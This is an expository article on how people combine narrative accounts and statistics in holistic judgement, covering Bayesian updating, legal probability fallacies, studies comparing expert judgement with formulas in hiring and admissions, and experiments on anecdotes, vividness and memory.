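# Narrative and quantitative evidence in holistic judgement: how people weigh them and what it does to accuracy

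## What narrative and quantitative evidence are, and how a correct judgement would combine them

Narrative evidence is a qualitative account of a particular event, person or interaction, such as a job interview, a letter of recommendation, a neighbour's call to a child protection line, or a tester's description of how an AI model misbehaved. Quantitative evidence is numbers that summarise or score many observations, such as an exam result, the default rate on a class of loans, or a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems). People who hire, lend, protect children, certify doctors or release AI models often have both kinds. They usually combine the two by holistic judgement, meaning in their heads, with no fixed rule for how much each item counts.

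Testing whether people combine narrative and quantitative evidence well requires a standard of comparison. Probability theory provides one, because it specifies how much a given account should change the judgement of someone who already has the numbers.

### A difference of form

Persuasion researchers distinguish the two kinds of evidence in much the same way. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, an article on how message type affects impressions of a speaker, uses Kreuter and colleagues' definition of a narrative as "a representation of connected events and characters that has an identifiable structure". *How to Communicate Food Safety after Radiological Contamination* borrows a definition of numerical messages as "arguments that utilize numbers to advance a point of view". Both definitions describe the form of the evidence and imply nothing about its quality.

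Narrative evidence can be representative, and quantitative evidence can be poorly measured. If a hospital interviews every twentieth patient it discharges, the stories it collects will represent its patients fairly well. Stories taken only from thank-you letters would be less representative. *Making decisions in a complex information environment* describes an experiment in which Fagerlin and colleagues gave two groups identical statistics on how well treatments worked, but varied how representative the accompanying anecdotes were. The anecdotes had a significant effect on which treatment people chose.

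Numbers can mislead just as badly. Sally Clark, a British mother, lost two infant sons, one in 1996 and one in 1998, and was tried for murdering them. A paediatrician testified that two cot deaths in a family like hers had a probability of 1 in 73 million. The jury convicted her, and she won only on appeal. The figure measured how rare two natural deaths are, but it needed to be compared with how rare double murder is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) puts the chance of a mother killing two babies at roughly 1 in 100 million. On those figures, two natural deaths were 1.37 times as likely as two murders.

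### Persuading, informing and improving the judgement

People often confuse whether a story is persuasive, whether it is informative, and whether it makes the final judgement more accurate. Persuasiveness depends on the audience. A story is informative about a hypothesis if people would tell it more often, or less often, when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Its effect on accuracy depends on both its persuasiveness and its informativeness, because a judge can give a mildly informative story so much weight that her judgement is less accurate than if she had never heard it.

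Much research addresses only persuasion, and its results conflict. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* lists reviews that found narratives more persuasive than statistics, but also experiments and a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that reported the reverse. Settling which is more persuasive would still leave the other two questions open. *When and why do people act on flawed science* describes a study by Borgida and Nisbett in which undergraduates choosing future courses followed the recommendations of a handful of fellow students but were not influenced by average ratings from hundreds of students, which were better evidence.

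The design of *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* separates persuasion from information more fully. Participants judged whether B-12 injections work for chronic headaches. Some saw only summary statistics, and others also saw one patient's bad experience, which added no information to the summary. A reader who had absorbed the statistics therefore had no reason to change their judgement, but, as the title states, anecdotes still had an effect.

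### Bayes' rule and the surgical unit

Bayes' rule gives the correct revision of a probability when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}$$

Posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Odds are the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the particular case, and they usually come from a base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the relevant group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence is diagnostic unless this ratio is exactly one, in which case it is nondiagnostic and should not change the odds, however striking it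 is.

Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia repeats an example by Triggs and Buckleton, in which a prosecutor points out that a child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not suffered abuse do so. Whether the rocking is evidence of abuse also depends on how many abused children rock. If that figure is also 3%, the ratio is one and the rocking is no evidence of abuse, even though the prosecutor's statistic sounds damning.

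In an invented example, a hospital's figures put the chance that a surgical unit is unsafe at 10%. A patient then describes a frightening night on the ward, and an unsafe unit is three times as likely as a safe one to produce such an account. The account therefore triples the odds that the unit is unsafe, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability to 25%.

Counting gives the same answer. If ten of a hundred units like this one were unsafe, and we asked one patient in each, we could count how many would give an account of this sort. At rates of three in ten patients at unsafe units and one in ten at safe units, we would expect such accounts from three unsafe units and nine safe ones, and three out of twelve is 25%. Laboratory medicine uses the same arithmetic. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* gives the ratio for a test result as the true-positive rate divided by the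 false-positive rate.

A hospital board that finds the patient very convincing might treat her account as twenty times as likely if the unit is unsafe as if it is safe. The odds become 20 to 9 and the probability 69%, which is 44 percentage points above the correct 25%. A board that dismisses her as "just one anecdote" stays at 10%, which is 15 points too low. The account was informative, yet the board that took it most seriously ended up further from the correct probability than the board that ignored it. A board could also forget the base rate and start from even odds, which would take it to 75% even with the correct ratio of three.

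Legal scholars have names for errors of both sorts. Suppose blood at a crime scene matches the defendant, and 5% of unconnected people would match too. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that he is 95% likely to be the source. With a prior probability of 1%, the right figure is about 17%. The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss the match as worthless because, in a town of 10,000 people, some 500 would match and the defendant is only one of them. But the match has raised his probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500, a twentyfold rise.

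Nobody knows the likelihood ratio for a patient's story. Even for laboratory tests, *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, warns of wide confidence intervals around the ratios and difficulty estimating the starting probability. One remedy is to try a range of values. If the board thinks the patient's account is two to five times as likely if the unit is unsafe as if it is safe, the probability that it is unsafe is between 18% and 36%. That range is vague, but it rules out both 10% and 69%.

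### A second account of the same incident

Suppose a second patient comes forward and her account also has a ratio of three. It seems the board should multiply the odds by three again, which would make them 9 to 9, so the unit would be as likely to be unsafe as safe.

This is correct only if the two accounts are independent once the true state of the unit is given. Accounts from two patients who had different operations in different months might be nearly independent. But suppose the second patient lay in the next bed and describes the same night. The board then needs the ratio for the second account given the first. That ratio is close to one, because a neighbour who saw the same events would report them about as readily at a safe unit that had one bad night as at an unsafe unit that has many. The probability therefore stays close to 25%. The second account still adds a little evidence,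 because it can dispel a suspicion that the first patient imagined the events.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two security cameras trained on the same spot. If the first films somebody who resembles the defendant, the second will film the same person, so the second recording does not make it any more likely that the defendant was there. *Honey authenticity*, an article on forensic reporting of honey tests, gives a working rule for combining findings. Three independent findings with likelihood ratios of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125, but when two findings are strongly correlated, a cautious analyst counts only one of them.

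Putting evidence into numbers does not prevent double counting. The figure of 1 in 73 million in the Clark trial came from squaring 1 in 8,543, the supposed chance of a single cot death in a family like the Clarks. Squaring assumes that the two deaths were independent, but brothers share genes and a home.

### How the account reached the board

The likelihood ratio also depends on how somebody chose the account. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) analyses this with an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a does not know which two. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names b. Prisoner a's chance of execution now seems to have dropped from 2/3 to 1/2, since only he and c remain.

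Prisoner a's chance of execution has not changed, provided the jailer has no preference between naming b and c. If c is to be spared, the jailer has to say "b". If a is to be spared, he can say "b" or "c", and suppose he decides by tossing a coin. The answer "b" is then twice as probable if c is spared as if a is, so a's chance of execution is still 2/3. The result is different if the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can. If that jailer says "c", b must be the one spared, and a is certain to die.

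Being told something can carry more information than the fact that it is true. One can safely ignore this difference only if the probability of receiving the report is the same in every state of the world in which the report would be true. Grünwald and Halpern examine this condition and show that it holds fairly infrequently.

The hospital board is in the same position as the prisoner. Its ratio of three applies to a patient who was not selected for what she would say. If a campaigner kept interviewing patients until one described something alarming, the ratio for that account would move towards one, because the same search would eventually find such a patient at a safe unit too. If the letter came from the hospital's press office, which normally forwards only praise and lets a complaint through when there are too many to hide, the ratio would be well above three. The patient's words may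 be identical in all these cases, so to weigh them the board has to find out how many patients were asked and what the others said.

Searching for evidence does not always weaken it, though. In 2008 police in the United States identified John Puckett by running a DNA profile from a 1972 crime through a database of 338,000 people. About 1 man in 1.1 million would match by chance. An expert for the defence multiplied that probability by the size of the database, got roughly one in three, and argued that the match was weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with her critics. Each comparison tests a different man, and every failure to match removes a rival suspect, so the search makes the match slightly stronger evidence against the man who does match. The total case against him may still be weak if there is no other evidence. The campaigner's case is different because her interviews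 all concern the same unit and she has left out the reassuring ones.

### Holistic and mechanical combination

Few boards do any of this arithmetic. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) defines holistic judgement as combining information in the mind to form a hypothesis about a person and then predicting from that hypothesis. Even a committee that writes three pages of reasons has judged holistically if no rule fixed the weights.

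Mechanical combination applies a rule, fixed in advance, in the same way to every case. For the Apgar score, for example, a midwife or doctor gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, including heart rate, respiration and muscle tone, and adds up the points. Mechanical and holistic judgement differ in how they combine information, and either can use narrative evidence. An interviewer's impression can enter a formula once she records it as a rating from 1 to 5. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* summarises the finding that formulas predict slightly but consistently better than experts. That finding is not by itself evidence against using narratives.

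The best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula is the broken-leg cue, a rare fact about one case that is absent from the formula and justifies setting its prediction aside. The name comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula might correctly give a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should expect him to stay at home. By Bayes' rule, if a fresh fracture is 200 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out, the odds that he will go fall from 9:1 to 9:200, a chance of about 4%.

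Narratives are the natural place to find such facts, because datasets rarely include a variable for something that almost never happens. But nearly every case contains some detail that feels special. A real broken leg has an extreme likelihood ratio, and the formula has not already counted it. Most details that tempt a judge to intervene don't meet both conditions, and Meijer and colleagues report that predictions tend to get worse when human judges make exceptions.

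### Measures of accuracy

The studies of real decisions use several measures of accuracy, and the choice can reverse a conclusion.

Correlation with outcomes measures how closely judgements rise and fall with what later happens. It is 0 when there is no relation, 1 when the relation is perfect, and negative when the judgements point the wrong way. The hit rate is the share of yes-or-no judgements that turn out right. The ROC curve plots the share of true cases a judge catches against the share of false cases the judge wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm falls. The area under the curve is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a board is well calibrated, about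 a quarter of the units it gives a 25% chance of being unsafe should prove unsafe.

Here are three boards judging the hundred surgical units from before. Each calls a unit unsafe if its estimate is above 50%.

| How the board treats an alarming account | Estimate with / without an account | Correlation | Hit rate | Area under the curve | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10% / 10% | none, as the estimates never vary | 90% | 0.50 | good |
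| Weighs it correctly | 25% / 8% | 0.18 | 90% | 0.60 | good |
| Treats it as twenty times as likely if unsafe | 69% / 10% | 0.18 | 84% | 0.60 | poor: 25% of the units rated 69% are unsafe |

The board that ignores patients' accounts is well calibrated and has a high hit rate, but it cannot tell one unit from another. The board that overreacts to them ranks the units exactly as well as the correct board does, but it judges nine safe units unsafe to catch three that are. It is more accurate than the board that ignores patients when measured by the area under the curve, but not when measured by the hit rate.

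Overweighting the account leaves the ranking intact here only because the units differ in nothing else. When there is other evidence, overweighting also makes the ranking less accurate. Suppose a test score correlates 0.5 with later job performance, an interview rating correlates 0.1 with it, and the two correlate 0.1 with each other. With the best possible weights, adding the interview raises the correlation with performance from 0.500 to just over 0.502. With equal weights, the correlation falls to 0.40. The interview is informative, but so weakly that almost any weight a person would naturally give it is too much. Meijer and colleagues advise leaving such information out of the procedure.

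## Hiring and admissions: interviews and letters beside test scores

Paul Meehl, the psychologist behind the broken-leg example, set the terms of the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert or an equation, given the same information about a person, better predicts what that person will do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) restates the question and lists information that might be used, including interviewers' ratings, facts about the person's life, test results and self-descriptions. Meehl's comparison therefore concerns how an employer should use an interview after holding it.

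That leaves open whether the employer would have judged just as well with no interview at all. Some evidence comes from the University of Texas Medical School at Houston, which the state legislature made admit 50 more students late in the 1979 admissions season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask each applicant whatever they like. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that after medical school and one postgraduate year, these students did not differ meaningfully from the rest in dropout, academic results, clinical performance or honours. A group of 50 is too small to reveal a slight difference, but the faculty had interviewed every applicant without picking out noticeably better doctors.

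### Experts and formulas on the same applicants

Most research in this field measures accuracy by the correlation between predictions and later outcomes, such as a supervisor's rating or a grade average. Psychologists call this correlation "validity", and they call holistic judgement "clinical" even when a personnel manager makes it.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, often about half, the two methods were about equally accurate. Experts did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview, which is a form of narrative evidence, though studies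 with interviews may differ from those without them in other ways too.

Only some of those studies concerned jobs or college places. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues looked only at these in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013) and found 17 usable studies with 25 samples. In each, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome from information that was as similar as the researchers could make it. Where the information differed, the experts usually had more.

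A regression formula fits the quirks of the sample used to set its weights, so it predicts better in that sample than it will for new applicants. Kuncel and colleagues therefore gave two corrected figures for the formulas. The higher figure is the estimated accuracy with ideal weights, and the lower is the estimated accuracy when an employer applies weights from one sample to new applicants.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula, perfected weights | Formula, new applicants | Experts |
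|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Formulas predicted job performance and grades better than holistic judgement did on either figure. Their lead in predicting advancement disappears on the stricter figure, and the training result comes from only 188 people. The formula had the higher uncorrected correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement and the formula 0.54.

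Kuncel and colleagues describe the rise in the correlation from 0.28 to 0.44 as an improvement of more than 50%, which is correct but can make the practical difference sound larger than it is. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two applicants turns out to be the better worker about 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.28 and 64.5% of the time at 0.44, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A firm that hires many people would still notice the difference. Selection raises the share of acceptable hires, and Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who takes the best 30% of applicants loses about a quarter of that gain by combining the information holistically.

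### Where the accuracy goes

An expert with good information about applicants can still lose accuracy by weighing it badly or by weighing it differently from one applicant to the next. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, from the 1950s, separates these two faults. In the model, the judge predicts an applicant's future from a set of cues (the "lens"), such as a test score, a grade average and an interview rating.

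The researcher fits two regressions to the same cues. One finds the weights that best predict the outcome. The other finds the weights that best reproduce the judge's own predictions, and so gives a formula that imitates her. The judge's accuracy is then

$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- *r* is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the best formula. It measures how predictable people are from these cues, and no judge can change it.
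- *Rs* is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the formula that imitates her. It measures how consistently she applies her own weights.
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas, and it is high when her usual weights are close to the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning the part of the outcome that the cues fail to explain and the part of her judgement that they fail to explain.

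The equation is an algebraic identity. If outcomes and judgements are both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, regression on the cues splits each into a part that follows the cues and a leftover. The parts that follow the cues have standard deviations *Re* and *Rs* and correlate at *G*, so they contribute *G·Re·Rs* to the overall correlation. The leftovers have standard deviations √(1−*Re*²) and √(1−*Rs*²), and they contribute the second term. Nothing else contributes, because the leftovers from a regression never correlate with its cues.

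Suppose a judge has excellent weights, *G* = 0.95, and a consistency of *Rs* = 0.7, in a setting where the best formula reaches *Re* = 0.6. If her leftover judgement is pure noise, *C* is 0 and her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.40. A formula that imitates her uses her weights, faults included, but applies them in the same way to everyone, so *Rs* becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.57. She has the same information as the formula but is less accurate because she applies her weights inconsistently, for example by being strict about test scores on Monday and lenient on Thursday.

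Inconsistency need not be a fault. She may depart from her usual weights because an applicant said something in the interview that the cues don't include. If such departures are well founded, *C* will be positive. In this example, √(1−0.6²) is 0.80 and √(1−0.7²) is 0.71, so each 0.10 of *C* adds about 0.057 to her accuracy. She needs a *C* of about 0.30 to match the formula that imitates her and about 0.35 to match the best formula.

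Researchers have estimated *C* many times. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found that people were fairly accurate on average. But Kuncel and colleagues, drawing on the published version of that analysis, report that *C* is typically zero or very small. This is why a formula that imitates a judge usually predicts better than the judge does. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found that the formula's advantage grows once researchers correct for measurement error.

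Interviews can provide useful information even when *C* is small. If the interviewer writes down a rating and the researcher includes it as a cue, the useful information it captures raises *Re*, and *C* covers only unrecorded information. When judges see only the listed cues, they have no private information to add, so a low *C* in such a task is weak evidence about a manager who has spent an hour with an applicant.

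### An interview with random answers

Dana and colleagues tested whether an interview improves a judgement. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict other students' grade averages for a semester. Each interviewed one student for 20 minutes, then received that student's earlier grade average and was told it was the best statistical predictor at the university. Most also used background information and earlier grades to predict the grades of a second student, whom they did not interview.

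In a study by Dana and colleagues, participants predicted students' grades with and without interviewing them, knowing their earlier grade average in both cases. Their predictions correlated 0.31 with actual grades when they had held an interview and 0.61 when they had not. Using the earlier average alone as the prediction would have given a correlation of 0.65. Dana and colleagues explain the interview's harm to accuracy by the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of good evidence.

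In one group, interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through the interview the interviewee secretly switched to random answers. The interviewee said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words fell in the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. No interviewer noticed. Asked whether the interview had given them valuable information, interviewers in this group rated their agreement at 3.31 on a four-point scale, against 3.00 for those who heard truthful answers to the same kind of question and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. Their predictions correlated 0.42 with actual grades, against 0.20 and 0.29 in the other groups. None of these differences between groups was statistically significant, so neither random nor truthful answers visibly improved the predictions.

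The lens equation can be used to check this, with earlier grades as the only cue and *Re* at 0.65. Predictions correlated 0.53 with earlier grades in the group with truthful restricted answers, 0.54 in the random group and 0.67 in the free-form group. If everything else in the predictions had been noise, their correlations with actual grades would have been about 0.34, 0.35 and 0.44. The observed correlations differ from these by no more than chance would allow in groups of about 25, so there is no evidence here that the interviewers learned anything useful beyond the earlier grades.

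Dana and colleagues illustrate how people make sense of random answers with a story about a real job applicant. Somebody had given her the wrong time, so she arrived 25 minutes late, thinking she was five minutes early. The panel offered her the job on the spot, and one interviewer later praised her for staying composed despite being late. She was calm because she did not know she was late. If the panel had disliked her, they could have interpreted the same calm as arrogance.

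The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they fail to improve it. The first experiment used only five interviewees, who supplied seven semester averages between them. In a second, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight other people. Their predictions correlated 0.28 with grades when they had seen an interview and 0.26 when they had not, so watching did not reduce accuracy. Earlier grades correlated only 0.37 with the grades being predicted for those eight people, which left less good evidence for an interview to dilute. When both experiments were combined, predictions made with interviews were still less accurate. In the second experiment, the researchers also told viewers that half the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine.

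Dana and colleagues then described the options to 169 students and asked which would help them predict most accurately. About 57% of them ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

Stuart Oskamp's much older experiment, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), separates confidence from accuracy more clearly. Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a real young man in four instalments. The first was a brief paragraph of basic facts, and the later ones covered his childhood, his education, and his life up to the age of 29. After each instalment, the judges answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes, each with five options, and estimated how often they were right. Between the first and last instalments, their accuracy went from 26% to 28%, when guessing would have given 20%, while their confidence rose from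 33% to 53%. The later instalments may have contained useful clues, but the judges' greater confidence was not evidence that they had found them.

### Private information and overrides

In two studies, experts predicted performance less accurately than a formula even though they had more information than it used. In a US Navy study from 1947 that Kuncel and colleagues include, interviewers had the trainees' test scores in front of them as they talked. Their judgements correlated 0.41 with later grades among 3,246 people, while the test scores alone, combined by formula, correlated 0.50. In a study from 1988, assessors knew the results of a mental ability test that the formula left out, but their judgements correlated 0.16 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the formula. Employers often defend their own judgement by saying that they know things the formula does not, but these results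 suggest that such knowledge adds little accuracy.

Meehl made a more general version of this argument: if people were good at spotting broken legs, they would be more accurate than formulas overall, and they are not. Dana and colleagues point out that this argument has a gap, because it counts all errors equally. A medical school might sensibly accept many small mistakes to avoid admitting one dangerous doctor, and that success would barely change a correlation across all applicants. We cannot rule this out from the averages. But interviewers would still have to recognise the rare case without raising many false alarms, and it is not obvious that people who find random answers informative can do that.

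Hiring records offer more direct evidence, since a manager who overrules a test is relying on whatever else she knows. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule its recommendations. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who stayed for less time. Some managers may have had useful information that the test didn't capture, but on balance the exceptions made hiring worse.

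The average can hide a few people who override a formula well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and they seemed to make more use of relevant private information and react less to striking events. A positive *C* is therefore possible in real decisions. But people who override a formula tend to believe they belong to the 10%, so an employer needs a record of past overrides to identify those who do.

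Another objection is that a formula goes out of date as jobs change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of managerial work look much as they did in the 1940s and 1950s, and that a formula still works with fairly large errors in its weights as long as none of them has the wrong sign. An expert who sees a change coming can adjust the weights. Firms with too few employees to estimate their own weights can take them from published research.

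Most employers prefer holistic judgement to decision rules. In *Education Increases Decision-Rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2021) attribute this preference partly to concerns about autonomy and professional status and partly to ignorance of the research. They gave 171 people in the Netherlands, most of them students, a decision rule they could use to predict others' performance. Some first watched a short video explaining why such rules work. Those who saw it followed the rule more closely and predicted more accurately that day, but their advantage in accuracy was gone a month later. Paying people for accuracy slightly increased their use of the rule, whereas in earlier experiments payment had led people to try harder, abandon the rule and predict worse.

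In one of those earlier experiments, Arkes and colleagues (1986) made the extra information random, so nobody could have beaten the rule by using it. Neumann and colleagues used real data, so their participants had a chance of beating it.

### Outcomes that grades and ratings miss

Medical schools want doctors who are honest and kind, as well as students who will earn the good grades that a formula fitted to grades can predict. If interviewers detect such qualities but a study's outcome measure leaves them out, the study will underestimate the interviewers' accuracy.

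The evidence gives this objection some support. In the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, experts came closest to the formulas on academic outcomes other than grades, which were faculty evaluations, comprehensive examinations and completing a degree, but the experts' figure for these outcomes comes from only 161 students. Experts also matched the formulas on advancement at work, on the stricter figure. One possible reason is that senior managers decide on promotions and may be swayed by the same manner and bearing that impressed the assessors. In that case, the assessors predicted how well candidates would impress their managers rather than how well they would do the job.

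*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters correlate only weakly with most measures of how students do, but that they add a little information about who will finish a degree, which test scores and earlier grades predict poorly. One would hope for this from a narrative, because a teacher who has watched a student for two years has seen whether she gives up when work goes badly, and a three-hour exam does not measure that.

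The Houston figures count against the objection, since the school's outcomes included clinical performance as well as marks.

### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated the correlation between structured interviews and job performance at 0.42, after correcting for statistical distortions. This was the highest figure for any common selection method, compared with 0.31 for tests of mental ability and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Employers can therefore get some of their best evidence by listening to people describe what they have done, provided the questions and scoring are set in advance.

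Traditional interviews do worse partly because they are unreliable. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (2018), a review of medical school admissions, pools 33 studies to estimate the correlation between the scores the same applicants would get if they went through the whole process twice, with different interviewers and questions on a different day. The correlation is about 0.42, so an interview score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than 0.65, the square root of that figure. Agreement among the members of one panel is weak evidence of this kind of reliability, because they all heard the same answers on the same day.

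The interview's correlation with later outcomes is lower still, at about 0.29 after correction, but even a traditional interview contains some information. Suppose again that a test score correlates 0.5 with performance and 0.1 with the interview rating. If the interview correlates 0.29 with performance, as the medical review suggests, the best weights raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.56, and equal weights raise it to 0.53. An employer who weights the two equally in his head, with a consistency of 0.7 and no useful private information, gets 0.7 × 0.53, or 0.37. He would do better to ignore the interview and rank the applicants by test score alone, which gives 0.50.

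*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Their interview transcripts contained more information relevant to hiring, yet recruiters gave more weight to the test when judging them. Since starts and month-long stays rose by almost the same proportion, the people hired after AI interviews were about as likely to stay for a month as those hired after human ones. Recruiters therefore hired more people from a similar pool of applicants without a visible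 fall in quality, though staying for a month is a weak measure of quality.

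## Belief experiments: the effect of a story and a statistic at once and a day later

In belief experiments, researchers give people a story, a number or nothing, and record how far their opinions move. This makes the effect of one account easier to measure than in recruitment, where the recruiter knows much else about each applicant. Few of these experiments have an outcome to check the opinions against, so most measure influence but not accuracy.

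### A case that readers know to be unusual

Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, a short web summary, describes one of the best-known of these experiments, which Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett ran in 1980. They gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare, telling some that she was typical of people on welfare and others that she was atypical. They also had a control group. Both groups of readers drew conclusions about welfare recipients in general.

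Readers were wrong to let the warning that the woman was unusual make so little difference. Someone who thought that no such woman existed does learn something from her story. But a reader who knows she is unusual should change their view of recipients much less than a reader who believes she is typical, because such a story would be almost as likely to turn up whatever most recipients were like.

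### Vivid and dry versions of a message

A popular explanation at the time was that stories are vivid, and vivid information gets more weight than it deserves. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross called information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete and close to the reader in time or place. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, found that vividness often had no effect on attitudes, and that when it did, it could make them either more or less favourable.

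Blondé and Girandola then pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Some compared a photograph with a scientific diagram, others a testimonial with neutral text. The vivid version moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than the dry version did, and intentions by 0.39 more. The difference in attitudes means that a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version has a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of the dry one about 59% of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the figures behind it. In two experiments they describe, people rated a vivid message as more persuasive although it had not changed their attitudes any more than the dry version.

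The article *Beyond the Obvious* takes the opposite view, that vivid information carries disproportionate weight, and cites Borgida and Nisbett's experiment on course choices. But a clean test of vividness would present the same information in different ways, and this experiment compared a few students' recommendations with a table of average ratings, which contain different information. Anecdotes may therefore influence people a great deal even if vividness itself does little, for instance because readers overestimate how much one case tells them about others.

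Studies comparing anecdotes with statistics had also given mixed results when Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) pooled 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*. They found that anecdotes persuaded people more when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected the reader personally, and that statistics persuaded them more when it was low.

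This pattern does not show clearly how a professional committee would respond. A hospital board reviewing a surgical unit is dealing with health and a severe threat, which favours the anecdote, but the danger is to other people, which favours the statistic. A comparison across papers also cannot fully separate the effect of emotion from the other differences between, say, a cancer treatment and a brand of washing powder.

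### Guessing whether a review is positive

Most studies in this area measure opinions soon after people have read the material. Blondé and Girandola mention an early experiment in which vividness influenced judgement after a delay but not immediately. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) studied the effect of delay directly by measuring each person's belief twice, a day apart. They supplied no new information in between, so any change had to come from memory.

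Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) describe the procedure in the working paper behind the article. Participants guessed, for each of three hypothetical products, how likely it was that a randomly chosen review was positive. The researchers told them that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

Each participant then received a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. A typical statistic was that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. A story said whether one randomly selected review was positive or negative and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one negative story, Justin found that the fish looked stale, the sushi rolls fell apart and the waiter was rude.

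Accurate guesses earned a better chance of a $30 prize. If *q* is the stated probability and the review turns out positive, the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *q*)². If it turns out negative, the chance is 1 − *q*². For someone who really believes the probability is *p*, the expected chance of winning is

$$1-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = 1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the chance of winning the prize otherwise, so an honest answer gives the best chance, though only by a little. Someone who should say 33% but has forgotten why, and says 50%, loses less than 3 percentage points of her chance at the prize, a loss worth about 83 cents. The computer also selected only a tenth of participants for a bonus, so participants had little financial reason to work at remembering.

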